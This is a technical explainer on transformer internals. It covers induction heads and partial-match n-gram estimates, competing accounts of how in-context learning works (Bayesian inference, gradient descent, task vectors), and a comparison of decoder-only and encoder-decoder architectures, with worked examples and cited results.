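Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then also improved with longer contexts, and deeper models did so earlier in training. In the other, they removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the benefit from longer contexts came from induction heads. They did not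 remove heads from their large models. For those models, they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most of the benefit as medium and correlational.

### Partial matches

An induction head as described above matches one token, which is often too little to predict the next one. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) extend the design to contexts of k tokens. The first layer has k heads, which copy in the tokens one place back, two places back, and so on. A single head in the second layer then compares the last k tokens of the prompt with the k tokens before each earlier position s. Their overlap is

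o(s) = Σᵣ βᵣ, summed over the places r = 1, …, k where the two contexts have the same token

Here β₁ is the strength of a match on the most recent token, β₂ on the one before it, and so on. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the predicted probability of a token m is

P(m) = Σ exp(o(s)) over the positions s that hold m / Σ exp(o(s)) over all positions s

For example, take the sequence A B C A B A A B, with k = 2, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 1 and no start token. The current context is A B, and six earlier positions have two tokens before them.

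| Two tokens before the position | Token at the position | Match with A B | Overlap | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | C | both tokens | 3 | 20.09 |
| B C | A | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| C A | B | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| A B | A | both tokens | 3 | 20.09 |
| B A | A | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| A A | B | older token | 1 | 2.72 |

The exponentials add up to 45.89. Token A contributes 22.09, C 20.09 and B 3.72, so the probabilities are 0.48 for A, 0.44 for C and 0.08 for B. Counting only exact matches would give A and C 0.5 each and B zero, because C and A have each followed the sequence A B once.

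D'Angelo and colleagues show that such a prediction is also a mixture of simpler ones. They write it out for equal strengths, but the same algebra works here. In the example, 48% of the prediction comes from positions after A B, 28% from all positions after B, 11% from all positions with A two places back, and 13% from how often each token occurs at the six positions. This resembles Jelinek and Mercer's smoothing, but the shares change with the prompt. If A B had not occurred before, its share would be zero and the other parts would make up the whole prediction, much as in backoff. The part that requires only A two places back corresponds to one of Nguyen's wildcard rules, applied to the prompt instead of the training text.

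Larger strengths bring the result closer to exact counting. Doubling both strengths in the example would lower the probability of B to 0.01. A long prompt needs larger strengths, because every position without a match still contributes 1 to the total. A thousand such positions would contribute 1,000, while two exact matches at 20.09 each would contribute about 40. Santos and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary attention, where many small weights on irrelevant positions can dilute the weights on relevant ones.

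A start token, which many models place before every text, can also prevent zero probabilities. In the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, the start token gets the same score κ in every context, and its value is spread evenly over the vocabulary V. This adds exp(κ) to the total and exp(κ)/|V| to each token's share. These additions, called pseudo-counts, have the same effect as if the model had seen every token a few extra times. If κ is 3 in the example, the start token weighs as much as one exact match, and A, C and B each gain 6.70. Their probabilities become 0.44, 0.41 and 0.16. When the β's are very large and κ grows with them, only the exact matches and the pseudo-counts remain, which is Laplace's method of adding a constant to every count.

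To test whether training produces anything like this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on random Markov chains with five tokens, in which the next token depended on the previous two. In one set of chains, the probabilities after each pair of tokens were unrelated to those after any other pair, so adding a constant to the counts was the best possible method. Models with a start token came close to that optimum and attended to the exact matches and the start token. In the other set, pairs that ended in the same token had similar continuations. There, the models also gave weight to partial matches and predicted better than every version of the add-a-constant method tested. They gave more weight to a match on the more recent token, as in the worked example. A model with every weight except β₁ and β₂ fixed by the theory did as well as the fully trained models.

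The proof shows only that a two-layer model without feed-forward layers can compute this estimate. In the experiments, a standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers learned similar attention patterns. But all the sequences came from Markov chains of a fixed order, while in natural language the number of relevant tokens varies from one sentence to the next. It is unknown whether induction heads in large language models weigh partial matches by this formula.

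Selected examples suggest that some heads in a large model match more than identical tokens. In their model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found a head that met their definition of an induction head but also helped with translation. When the prompt gave a sentence in English and then its beginning in French, the head attended to the English word that should come next. Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, even though the words were usually different. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads use the same mechanism on more abstract features computed by earlier layers, but they could not trace this in the weights.

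### What induction heads contribute in larger models

The evidence for induction heads comes largely from measuring how much better models predict later tokens than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues called this improvement in-context learning, but the term more often means doing a task from examples in the prompt. The two abilities can depend on different heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language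 Models* (2023) had already found that some of the heads with the largest effect on shuffled prompts do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other. When they removed induction heads without accounting for this correlation, the models did worse on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably,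 and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

Removing induction heads, however, had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads on the improvement in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This was true in models with at least 345 million weights, although the difference shrank in larger models. This result explains much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. Induction heads help predict repeated text, which is common in documents, but they are not the main reason these models can do a task from a few examples.

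Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in learning to use examples. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction heads had high function-vector scores earlier. They suggest that heads learn the simpler induction mechanism first and then replace it with the more useful function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform several functions at once, so that their induction scores fall as the other functions develop.

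Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how much this stage matters by suppressing copying during training. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one, they left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had appeared as a pair earlier in the context. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss, which roughly indicates how often an induction head could help, although many of these tokens, such as "the" after "of", are easy to predict in other ways. By the end of training, this model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the matching test, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. In a control run, leaving out the same number of tokens at random hardly affected copying.

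The two models then did 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The ordinary model got 20.6% right and the model with suppressed copying got 19.5%. In some tasks, the right answer was also the answer to one of the examples, so copying could help. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the other model got 22.1%. Both learned these tasks at about the same point in training.

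So models can learn to use examples without strong induction heads suddenly appearing. The experiment does not rule out a smaller role for induction heads, because the second model still had some weak ones. Both models got most answers wrong, and the main comparison used one training run of each. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

Even copying seems to require more than a few induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models, removing either the strongest induction head or the feed-forward layer at the same depth. Removing the layer impaired copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia's 70-million-weight model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the layer. This shows that copying depends on the feed-forward layer, but not that the layer does the matching, because removing a whole layer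 is a larger intervention than removing one head.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated from the weights alone how well each component's output lines up with what later components use as input. Grouping the heads by these connections put all five known induction heads in one group, along with heads known for other functions, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Deleting this group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its context. Wang also used the map to find two directions in the hidden state that matter for induction. Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of this ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. The heads evidently depend on a shared channel, as expected if an induction head must use what a previous-token head has added to the hidden state.

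How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how its layers were built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 3-billion-weight model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with few layers and grew by duplicating them during training, and the other applied the same block of layers several times. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt both alternatives more than the ordinary model, both on tasks with examples and at predicting later tokens. In the model that grew, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that already acted as induction heads when the model had few layers, and duplication had spread them across its layers.

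## How does a prompt tell the model which task to perform?

The prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" contains no instruction to give opposites, but a language model will usually continue it with "slow". That word doesn't occur in the prompt, so the model can't be copying it from there. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what the examples do. In the first, the model infers which of the tasks in its training text would have produced them. In the second, its layers run a learning algorithm on them. In the third, its layers compress them into a vector that sets the task for the rest of the computation. The first account describes the probabilities the model arrives at and the other two describe how it computes them, so more than one could be right.

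### Inferring a hidden task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the word-pair lists in the training text give opposites and 80% give associated words, such as "hot → sun". The probability of "cold" after "hot" is 0.5 in a list of opposites and 0.05 in a list of associated words. The same probabilities hold for "small" after "big" and "slow" after "fast". Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by the likelihood of the examples under that task, then divides by the sum of these products.

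| Pairs in the prompt | Prior × likelihood, opposites | Prior × likelihood, associated words | Probability that the task is opposites | Probability of "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The last column averages 0.5 and 0.05, weighted by the probabilities of the two tasks. In general,

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) p(task | prompt), summed over the tasks

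*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that models learn to infer what kind of text they are given because this helps them predict ordinary text. A Wikipedia biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict the next words better once it has inferred that the text is a biography. GPT-3 could use the same inference to complete "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

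Prompts don't look like training text, which makes the task harder to infer. For example, no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed in a simplified setting where each document has a hidden concept. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. As the number of examples grows, the top prediction becomes the best possible one, provided that each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples can give against it. In the table, each pair multiplies the odds in favor of opposites by 10. If a join could divide them by at most 3, the odds would still more than triple with every pair. Longer examples help because every token, including those in the inputs, is evidence.

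The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues trained small ones on 1,000 artificial documents drawn from five concepts. On prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer got 81% right and a 16-layer one got 85%, though they predicted ordinary documents equally well. An LSTM got 96%, so in-context learning doesn't depend on attention. In-context learning didn't appear when all the training documents came from one concept, and models trained on five concepts failed on prompts from other concepts.

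The Bayesian account is at most approximately true of trained models, however. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in this experiment, whereas the order of the pairs makes no difference in the table. A Bayesian probability must also equal the average of its possible values after the next observation, weighted by how probable each is. This is called the martingale property. In the table, an opposite as the first pair raises the probability of the opposites task from 0.2 to 0.71, and any other pair lowers it to 0.12. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86, so the average is still 0.2. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year in which language models violated this property, and which concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

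### Inferring a writer or character

The hidden variable could also be the kind of person who is writing. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus described GPT models as simulators of the processes that produce text, and the characters in their output as the things they simulate. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed a similar view of chatbots, in which the conversation so far fits many possible characters and each new line narrows the range.

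The model infers a character from the prompt in the same way it infers a task. If a prompt opens like a physician's case notes, the probability that a physician wrote it rises, and so does the probability of the words physicians use. The view also predicts that a prompt full of errors makes further errors more likely, because careless writers produced most of the training text that looks like it.

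Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot need not have picked anything. If the user asks for the final answer several times from the same point in the conversation, sampling may produce a different object each time, each consistent with the chatbot's earlier replies.

The simulator view helps explain why one set of weights can produce text in so many voices, and why post-training can make one of them, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the others. But almost any output fits some possible character, so the view makes testable predictions only when someone specifies the characters and their prior probabilities in advance, as Xie and colleagues did with their concepts. The view also doesn't explain how the network computes its output.

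### Examples with random labels

If examples only help the model identify a familiar task, their answers may not need to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt contained 16 examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, and scores usually stayed well above those without examples.

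Other changes lowered scores more. In most of the setups, replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Listing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. This fits the first account well, since a series of film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" points to sentiment classification even when half the labels are wrong.

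Later work showed that correct labels matter more than the original experiments suggested. Even in those experiments, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial sentences when the labels were random. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect varies with the wording of the prompt and the size of the model. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured the probability of the correct label instead of only checking which label was most probable. With Llama-2 70B, random labels lowered the average log-probability on all nine of their tasks. For film reviews the drop was 0.51, equivalent to multiplying a typical probability by 0.6. The drop grew with the number of examples and was greater in larger models, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion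 weights.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) explain the conflicting results by separating two abilities. Task recognition is the ability to identify, from the examples, a task the model learned in training. Task learning is the ability to pick up a new relation between inputs and labels from the examples. They isolated recognition by using random labels, and learning by removing all instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, reassigned for each prompt.

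With random labels, even models with 350 million weights scored above chance, but accuracy hardly improved with model size or more examples. Accuracy did improve with both when the labels were arbitrary symbols. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with symbols as with the ordinary labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model given symbols could still be recognizing a familiar task and learning only that 0 stands for "negative".

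Kossen and colleagues tried to rule this out with private messages that two of them had written to each other. The models had to predict which of the two had written a given message, which they could not have learned in training. The Llama-2 models did better than chance and improved with more examples. A Bayesian could reply that telling two writers apart is a familiar kind of task and only the writers are new. This explanation would require a much more flexible set of tasks than the five concepts in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

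Swapping the labels, so that good reviews count as "negative", makes the prompt conflict with what the model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models can follow swapped labels and small ones ignore them. Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models also followed swapped labels to some extent. But the models' predictions stayed less certain than with normal labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Under Bayes' rule with the likelihoods in the table, the probability of a task would rise from a prior of only 0.001 to above 0.99 after five pairs. If the models were inferring the swapped task this way, the gap should have kept closing.

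The models also gave more weight to recent examples. When a prompt contained equal numbers of normal and swapped examples, the predictions tended to follow whichever kind came last. Kossen and colleagues did not test models trained with human feedback, so chatbots may behave differently.

### Running a learning algorithm

If a model can learn something new from examples while its weights stay fixed, some part of its ordinary computation must carry out the learning. In 2022, two groups proposed that this part is gradient descent. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) showed how several transformer layers could perform one step of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) gave a simpler construction that needs only one attention layer with the softmax removed.

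Suppose the prompt gives N inputs xᵢ with numerical answers yᵢ, and a linear model predicts Wx. The loss is (1/2N) Σᵢ(Wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

so the prediction for a new input x is

Wx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention head computes this sum if its query is x, its keys are the xᵢ and its values are the yᵢ multiplied by η/N. This is the dual form again, with the examples in the prompt in place of the training text. The head's weights only select the input part of each position for queries and keys, and the answer part for values.

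Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer −1, η is 1, and the new input is (0.5, 0.5). The rule 2a − b for an input (a, b) fits both examples and gives 0.5 for the new input. The first layer computes ½(2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.25. It also replaces each example's stored answer with the remaining error, which gives 1 and −0.5. A second layer applies the same formula to these errors and adds 0.125, for a total of 0.375. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 0.5.

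Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on random linear problems with ten examples each. Its weights closely matched the construction, apart from a scaling factor. The layer also made the same errors as gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that first transforms the inputs so that each step makes more progress.

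The evidence is weaker for networks that more closely resemble real language models. In the main experiments, each position held an input together with its answer, and the researchers trained the network only to solve regression problems. When inputs and answers had separate positions, a two-layer network needed its first layer, which used a softmax, to combine each input with its answer. It then matched one step of gradient descent. Networks with a softmax in every layer matched gradient descent less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

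*Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that language models don't meet these assumptions, since nobody trains them specifically to learn from examples and their weights don't look like the constructed ones. Word tasks are a further problem because no algorithm could compute the capital of Egypt from two examples of other countries and their capitals. That knowledge has to come from the weights. The order of the examples also doesn't change the sum in the construction, but the models that Kossen and colleagues tested were influenced more by recent examples.

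Researchers also disagree about which algorithm small transformers learn, even for linear problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a method that uses the curvature of the loss and needs fewer steps than gradient descent. For nonlinear functions, *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer that performs kernel smoothing exactly, and reports that trained attention scores correlated strongly with a Gaussian kernel. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that showing that the weights needed for such a construction exist doesn't show that training will find them.

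Good predictions cannot distinguish this account from the Bayesian one either. The random problems in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments had no noise, and their rules were drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. Under these conditions, gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough converges to the Bayesian prediction.

### A vector that stands for the task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for a representation of the task inside ordinary language models. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", whose answer is "Yellow". A model could answer by comparing "Corn" with every example, or it could first infer the rule from the examples and then apply it to "Corn" without using them again.

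To test the second possibility, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", ran the model partway through its layers and saved the hidden state at the final arrow, which could not contain any information about "Corn". They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, without examples, and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the saved vector. Across 18 simple tasks and models with 2.8 billion to 30 billion weights, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. With neither the vector nor the examples, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

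In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the examples in the prompt but inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other mismatched pairings, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. When they multiplied task vectors by the unembedding matrix, the top tokens sometimes described the task. For the vector for naming capitals, they included "capital" and "cities", although neither word was in the prompt.

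*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* builds such a vector from function-vector heads. For GPT-J, the researchers averaged each of ten heads' outputs over many prompts for one task, summed the averages, and added the sum to the hidden state at the end of a new prompt. They tried this on prompts with no examples and on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples with unshuffled answers.

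| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When a prompt introduced a word and stopped just before defining it, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time. Adding the vector for opposites raised this to 55.2%. Adding the vector in the last layers has little effect, so the vector evidently doesn't contain the answer. Later layers still have to compute "slow" from "fast", using what the model learned in training.

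These experiments are evidence against the idea that the model answers by finding the examples most similar to the new input, because for these tasks it can usually answer from a summary made before it receives that input. But most of the tasks need only a word or two as an answer, and one vector may not be able to represent a task with several steps. More recent work studies harder cases, such as the vector for understanding negated sentences in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026).

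Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model forms the task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which attention could easily produce. The task vector account is compatible with the other two, since the vector could hold the result of Bayesian inference or a learning algorithm.

### Recalling a task or learning one

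Recognition and learning seem to depend partly on different attention heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied models with 3 billion to 34 billion weights on classification tasks with eight examples. They scored each head by how much its output makes the whole set of possible labels more prominent (recognition) and how much it raises the correct label relative to the others (learning).

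Suppose the unembedding vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A head that outputs (3, 3, 0) raises both labels equally. Its recognition score is 4.24, the length of the part of its output that lies in the plane of the labels, and its learning score is zero. If the correct label is "positive", a head that outputs (1, −1, 0) has a lower recognition score of 1.41. Its learning score is also 1.41, which is the difference it makes between the two labels, 2, divided by 1.41.

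Induction heads were mostly recognition heads. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. This makes sense for classification, where the possible labels are already in the prompt and a head can copy all of them without determining which one fits. Learning heads attended more to the new input. Yang and colleagues also explain why task vectors work. Without examples, the hidden state points largely away from the possible labels, and the recognition heads' output turns it toward them.

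Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning. Two small models, combined in a way that adapts to the task, outperformed a single model more than twice as large.

Whether a model can learn a new task may depend on how many different tasks it was trained on. D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, with a new random chain in every sequence, so the models had no already learned chain to recall. The models approximated the add-a-constant method, which, for chains with unrelated rows, gives exactly the same predictions as Bayes' rule with a prior that covers every possible chain. In that case, learning a new chain and inferring a hidden one are the same calculation. Unlike the prior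 in the table of opposites, which covers two tasks, this prior covers a continuous range.

Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for their regression problems. Their bound on a transformer's error has two parts, one that shrinks as the number of training tasks grows and one that shrinks as the prompt gets longer. A model trained on too few tasks can therefore keep making errors however many examples the prompt contains, which is consistent with how Xie and colleagues' five-concept models failed on new concepts.

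## How does a decoder-only model differ from an encoder-decoder model?

The first transformer was a translation system with two stacks of layers: an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. A decoder-only model uses one stack to process the prompt and write the output. Both designs can translate, summarize and answer questions, but their hidden states contain different information about the prompt.

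### One sentence in three designs

The German sentence "Er macht die Tür auf" means "He opens the door". With "zu" in place of "auf", it means "He closes the door", so the meaning of the verb "macht" depends on the last word. Suppose each word is one token.

An encoder-decoder model first runs the five German tokens through the encoder. The encoder has no causal mask, so every position can draw on all five tokens, and the hidden state for "macht" can already contain the information that the door opens. The decoder then produces the English tokens one at a time. Each decoder block applies self-attention, which lets the current position draw on the English tokens so far, and then cross-attention, which compares a query from the current position with keys from the encoder's final layer. That layer also supplies the values. The German sentence affects the translation only through cross-attention.

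A decoder-only model receives the German sentence and the translation so far as one sequence, "Er macht die Tür auf ⇒ He", where ⇒ is a token that marks the start of the translation. The causal mask applies to the German tokens too, so the hidden state for "macht" can draw only on "Er" and "macht", and it is the same whether the sentence ends in "auf" or "zu". The model can first combine "macht" with "auf" at the position of "auf". It can still predict "opens" after "He", because the position of "He" can draw on both words.

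A prefix model has a single stack, like a decoder-only model, but all the prompt tokens can attend to each other, as in an encoder. The causal mask applies only to the tokens after the prompt. For a prompt of five German tokens, a causal mask allows 15 of the 25 possible query-key pairs, while a prefix mask allows all 25 without adding any weights.

| | Encoder-decoder | Prefix model | Decoder-only |
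|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks of layers | Two | One | One |
| "macht" can draw on | All five German tokens | All five German tokens | "Er" and "macht" |
| "He" draws on German hidden states from | The encoder's final layer | The same layer | The same layer |
| Softmax at "He" | Separate for German and English | Joint | Joint |

### A decoder-only model rewritten as an encoder-decoder

In *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) made the designs easier to compare by rewriting a decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder. They treat the computation at the source positions as the encoder and the computation at the output positions as the decoder. The rewritten model behaves like the original. Apart from the causal mask on the source, it differs from a standard encoder-decoder in five ways:

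- The encoder and decoder share the same weights.
- Each decoder layer attends to the encoder layer at the same depth, instead of to the encoder's final layer.
- A single attention step covers both the source and the output so far.
- The training loss includes predicting the source text as well as the output.
- Position numbers continue from the source into the output. After a source of five tokens, the output starts at 6 instead of 1.

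Fu and colleagues call this a regularized encoder-decoder because the shared weights and the loss on the source both limit overfitting. They expect both features to help, along with the links between layers, which give the decoder access to several levels of source information. They consider the continuous positions and the joint attention step harmful.

### Does attention to the source weaken as the output grows?

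A cross-attention head puts all its attention weight on the source, while a joint-attention head splits it between the source and the output, which gets longer at every step. If every position got equal weight, the five German tokens would get 83% of the total with one output token and 20% with twenty. Fu and colleagues call this the attention degeneration problem and argue that it makes a decoder-only model gradually less sensitive to its source.

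To analyze the problem, they define the sensitivity of a head's output zᵢ at step i to a source vector xⱼ as the norm of the matrix of derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ. This measures how strongly a small change in xⱼ can change zᵢ. They show that the sensitivity is at most C times the attention weight on source token j, where C is a constant. They then assume that every position has an equal chance of receiving attention, so the expected weight is 1/N in cross-attention over N source tokens and 1/(N + i) in joint attention. A standard inequality for how far a bounded random quantity can exceed its average then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ²,

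cross-attention: ‖∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ‖ ≤ C(1/N + √ln(1/δ))

joint attention: ‖∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ‖ ≤ C(1/(N + i) + √ln(1/δ))

The second bound is lower and falls as the output grows, but a lower upper bound doesn't mean that the sensitivity itself is lower. The term containing √ln(1/δ) also doesn't shrink with length, and it is much larger than the term that does. At 95% confidence it equals 1.22. With 20 source tokens, the bound for joint attention falls only from 1.27C at the first output token to 1.24C at the fiftieth. Since no attention weight can exceed 1, the sensitivity can't exceed C in any case, so the bounds could add information only at confidence levels below about 86%.

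The assumption of equal chances also leaves out what heads learn. If all other positions have equal scores, a head that keeps 90% of its weight on one source token has to score that token 5.4 higher than the others when there are 25 positions in total, and 9.1 higher when there are 1,000. Longer outputs therefore make this only a little harder.

The case for attention degeneration rests on measurements by Fu and colleagues, who made small random changes to source vectors in trained translation models and recorded how much the attention output changed at each step. The effect declined as the translation got longer in the decoder-only model, but not in the encoder-decoder. The decoder-only model's translations averaged 21.45 tokens, slightly fewer than the encoder-decoder's 21.85 and the human translations' 22.57. After about 50 tokens, the decoder-only model produced noticeably more words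 that had no basis in the source or the human translation, but such words made up only about 5% to 7% of the output in all the models.

### Results on translation and other tasks

Fu and colleagues trained six-layer models of each kind on IWSLT'14, a collection of translated talks, in 13 language combinations. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how much the short word sequences in a model's output overlap with those in a human translation, here from 0 to 100.

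| Model | Weights | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 47.1 million | 31.86 |
| Decoder-only | 29.3 million | 30.45 |
| Decoder-only, positions restarting at the output | 29.3 million | 30.77 |
| Prefix model | 29.3 million | 31.43 |
| Decoder-only, with an extra attention layer for the source | 35.6 million | 31.57 |

The first two rows don't compare the two models fairly, because the encoder-decoder has 61% more weights. The prefix model is a more informative comparison, because it has exactly as many weights as the decoder-only model and the same joint softmax. It closes about 70% of the gap, so much of the decoder-only model's disadvantage could come from the causal mask on the source. Adding an attention layer that attends only to the source closes about 79% of the gap, but it also adds weights. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap, and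 we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap is due to each cause.

On WMT'16, a larger translation collection, the encoder-decoder's lead was larger, with a score of 21.8 against 17.1. The decoder-only model scored higher on two tasks that turn database entries, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into sentences, with 62.9 against 61.6 on WebNLG and 60.4 against 59.7 on E2E. On a third data set, WITA, the decoder-only model did better on three of five measures, but its BLEU score was lower, at 38.2 against 42.7.

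Fu and colleagues attribute these successes to the loss on the source. The input and output are in the same language here, so learning to predict the input also trains the model to write the output. Without this loss, the decoder-only model's score fell to 60.7 on WebNLG, below the encoder-decoder's. On E2E it fell only to 60.2 and stayed above the encoder-decoder's, so the loss can't be the whole explanation.

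Their explanation for news summaries is less convincing. The encoder-decoder did slightly better on two of three measures. They attribute this to attention degeneration because the articles are much longer than the summaries. But by their own analysis, the problem should be mildest when the source is much longer than the output. With an article of 400 tokens and a summary of 25, the expected weight on a source token falls only from 1/400 to 1/425.

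### Larger models

These translation models are far smaller than modern language models, which are also trained on general text before being tuned for particular tasks. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion weights, on 1.6 trillion tokens, then tuned them on more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions.

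Perplexity fell at similar rates in both designs as the models grew. With the same number of weights, decoder-only models had lower perplexity but took about twice as much compute to train. With the same compute, the results were close, though encoder-decoder models did slightly better on small compute budgets and decoder-only models did better on large ones. The table shows average benchmark scores for the models with 8 billion weights.

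| | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | Decoder-only, tuned with a prefix mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, no examples in the prompt | 20.04 | 31.13 | |
| Before tuning, with examples | 35.13 | 43.37 | |
| After tuning, no examples | 59.69 | 58.26 | 63.03 |
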